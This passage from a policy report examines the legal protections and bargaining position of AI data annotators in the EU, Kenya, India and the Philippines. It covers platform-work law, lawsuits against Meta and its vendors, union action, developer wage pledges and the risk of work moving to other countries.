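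The directive lets annotators take their ratings to another platform, which could help someone who has spent months building a good record on one that no longer has work in their language. It also bars platforms from identifying people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. This limits one way of catching workers who hold several accounts, so vendors may have to rely more on other checks.

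The directive covers only work that people do inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. It could not help a Hausa speaker in Kano who compares answers for a German company. It could help annotators in the EU who work in Europe's smaller languages, such as Estonian and Basque, and migrants there who speak African or Asian languages.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Until Germany passes a law, an annotator in Berlin generally can't use the directive against a private platform. Unions also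 warn that some governments may use the occasion to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

### Kenya, India and the Philippines

Annotators in these countries mostly depend on national law, which protects employees much better than contractors. The best-known test of whether outsourced employees can also hold the client responsible is in Kenya, where Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama, sued Sama and its client Meta in 2022. In 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, over the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed both cases to continue.

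That ruling settled where the moderators could sue, but not whether Meta was their employer or owed them anything. Meta has argued that it was not responsible for the conditions of workers an intermediary hired. If the moderators win on that point, developers will have a strong reason to check how their vendors in Kenya treat people. The result would affect vendors' employees first, while freelancers on a platform such as Remotasks would still have to show that they had an employer.

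India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, recognises gig and platform workers as a separate group but doesn't give them a minimum wage. It requires platforms to pay 1–2% of their annual turnover into a welfare fund, up to a limit of 5% of what they pay these workers. Its list of businesses includes ride-hailing and food delivery but not data labelling, though a final category for other services could include it. If it does, a platform that pays annotators $125,000 would contribute at most $6,250. The fund might help an annotator who falls ill, but not one whose account has been closed.

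Under the Philippine Labor Code, a client can be jointly liable when its contractor fails to pay employees' wages. The rule is hard to use against a client abroad, and it doesn't help people whose contracts class them as self-employed unless they can show that they are employees. Enforcement is also a problem. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. They also said they had no health insurance or paid leave.

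### Getting the records

Many disputes depend on records only the company holds, such as how long a task took or why software flagged an account. African content moderators have used European data-protection law to request their own records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of the personal data a company has about them. It can apply to data a company handles through its European operations even when the person lives in Africa, so it covers some workers the platform directive leaves out.

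A moderator who obtained their working times and performance scores could use them to check for unpaid hours or challenge a dismissal, but would still need a court, a regulator or a union to act on the information. Data requests also work less well when there is a chain of contractors, because the developer may hold the performance scores while a vendor holds the payroll, and a worker may not know which company to ask. The Convention would require countries that ratify it to give platform workers a similar right to see, correct and delete their data.

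### The client's influence

Silva's report is mainly about the commercial terms that technology companies set for vendors, though it also mentions a platform Google used that made workers give up the right to take legal action as a group. One large client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually has several vendors to choose from. Such a vendor will find it hard to refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline, and has little money left to raise wages.

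Annotators who win better pay can quickly lose it, as happened at Appen. American workers who rated answers for Google's AI model won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later, in 2024, Google announced that it would end its contract with Appen, a contract that had supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Silva's account doesn't prove that the raise was the reason, but workers at other vendors could easily have concluded that it was.

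A change of ownership can have the same effect. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49% of Scale AI, Google, which had provided about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, said it would stop using the company, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. A law guaranteeing these workers a fair hourly wage would not have prevented the loss of orders.

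Silva asked seven companies for comment and quotes replies from three. Amazon pointed to standards that require its suppliers to keep workers safe and treat them with dignity. Appen said its new rates guarantee at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said that its contributors choose when they work, and that there was no evidence Meta's investment had affected their earnings or opportunities.

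### Unions, strikes and dismissals

Organising has brought some gains, including the raise at Appen and the slightly longer contracts at CloudFactory that followed the Data Labelers Association's campaign in Kenya. The association can also speak publicly for workers whose secrecy agreements or fear of dismissal keep them quiet. But its members work for many companies, and refusing work on a platform has little effect if thousands of others stay logged in.

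Workers can also lose their jobs after speaking up. Silva cites reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a vendor that helped improve Google's Gemini models, fired American workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Google and Meta have both argued in court that the vendor is the employer. This leaves workers to bargain with a company that may not control the budget.

In January 2026, employees of the contractor Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes training AI, went on strike for union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. Employees who share an office and an employer can organise a strike much more easily than freelancers who have never met. The demand for better redundancy terms makes sense in an industry where a client can leave at short notice.

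Annotators in a small language might have an advantage in bargaining, since 200 people could all join one WhatsApp group and the developer could not replace them if they stopped work together. But competition law in some countries treats contractors as separate businesses, so they can break it by agreeing on a minimum price. The Convention would help because it requires governments to respect freedom of association and collective bargaining for contractors as well as employees.

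### Promises from developers

Some developers set their own standards. Anthropic, for example, has stated a minimum of $16 an hour for annotators. That is about 13 times the average hourly earnings of the Egyptian platform workers and 11 times what Karya's workers earned on Pariksha. At that rate, wages for the 100,000-comparison order would be $400,000 instead of $125,000, and a university group that wanted 2,000 comparisons would pay $8,000.

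A minimum like this protects annotators only if someone checks that they receive it. If a developer pays a vendor by the hour and the vendor pays a subcontractor by the task, nobody may notice that annotators are earning less than the minimum, especially if their training and waiting are unpaid. Annotators can't report a breach if they don't know whose data they are labelling, as was the case for some Kenyans on Remotasks. No public audit seems to have compared the minimum promised in a developer's contract with what annotators were paid.

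Amazon screens vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and asks whether their employees sign secrecy agreements, but Silva found no sign that it looks at pay or working conditions. Google has guidelines for ethical sourcing of data work, and a Microsoft assessment identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks in its AI supply chain. Neither company publishes enough about its vendors for outsiders to tell whether the guidelines or the assessment have changed anything.

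Of the four suppliers on Silva's list that Fairwork had rated, two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected freedom of association and none guaranteed a living wage. Even without a new law, a developer could improve on this by naming its vendors, requiring minimum pay that covers training time in every subcontract, and giving annotators a way to contact it directly.

### Would stricter rules drive the work away?

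Developers can respond to higher costs in one country by sending work to another. Silva warns of a "race to the bottom" in which governments weaken labour law to attract investment, and gives Kenya as an example. The risk of losing work is a serious objection to stricter rules for tasks that people almost anywhere can do, such as outlining pedestrians or comparing answers in English. A Kenyan who loses that work because of a well-meant law may be worse off.

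The objection is weaker for languages whose speakers mostly live in one country. A developer that wants comparisons in Kikuyu needs people from Kenya, and one that wants Gondi needs people from India. Either might find some speakers in London or Toronto, but would probably have to pay them more. Annotators are less protected when their language is spoken in several countries. Swahili work could move from Kenya to Tanzania, and Hausa work from Nigeria to Niger, so rules would be more effective if neighbouring countries adopted them together.

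Stricter rules would hardly affect whether developers replace annotators with AI. AI judgments are already so much cheaper that any developer concerned only with price would use them. Developers pay people to catch unnatural phrasing and invented facts that AI judges miss, and they would still need this if wages rose. That need may disappear as AI judges improve, with or without stricter rules.

The greater risk for a small language is that the developer gives up on it. Few companies expect to earn much from a language with 100,000 speakers, so even a modest increase in cost could end a project. But some protections are cheap. Paying each of the 200 annotators $5 an hour for ten hours of training would add $10,000 to a wage bill of $125,000, or 8%. Giving annotators a written reason for closing their account, and having a person check it, would cost even less with so few annotators, if the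 vendor has someone who can read their work.
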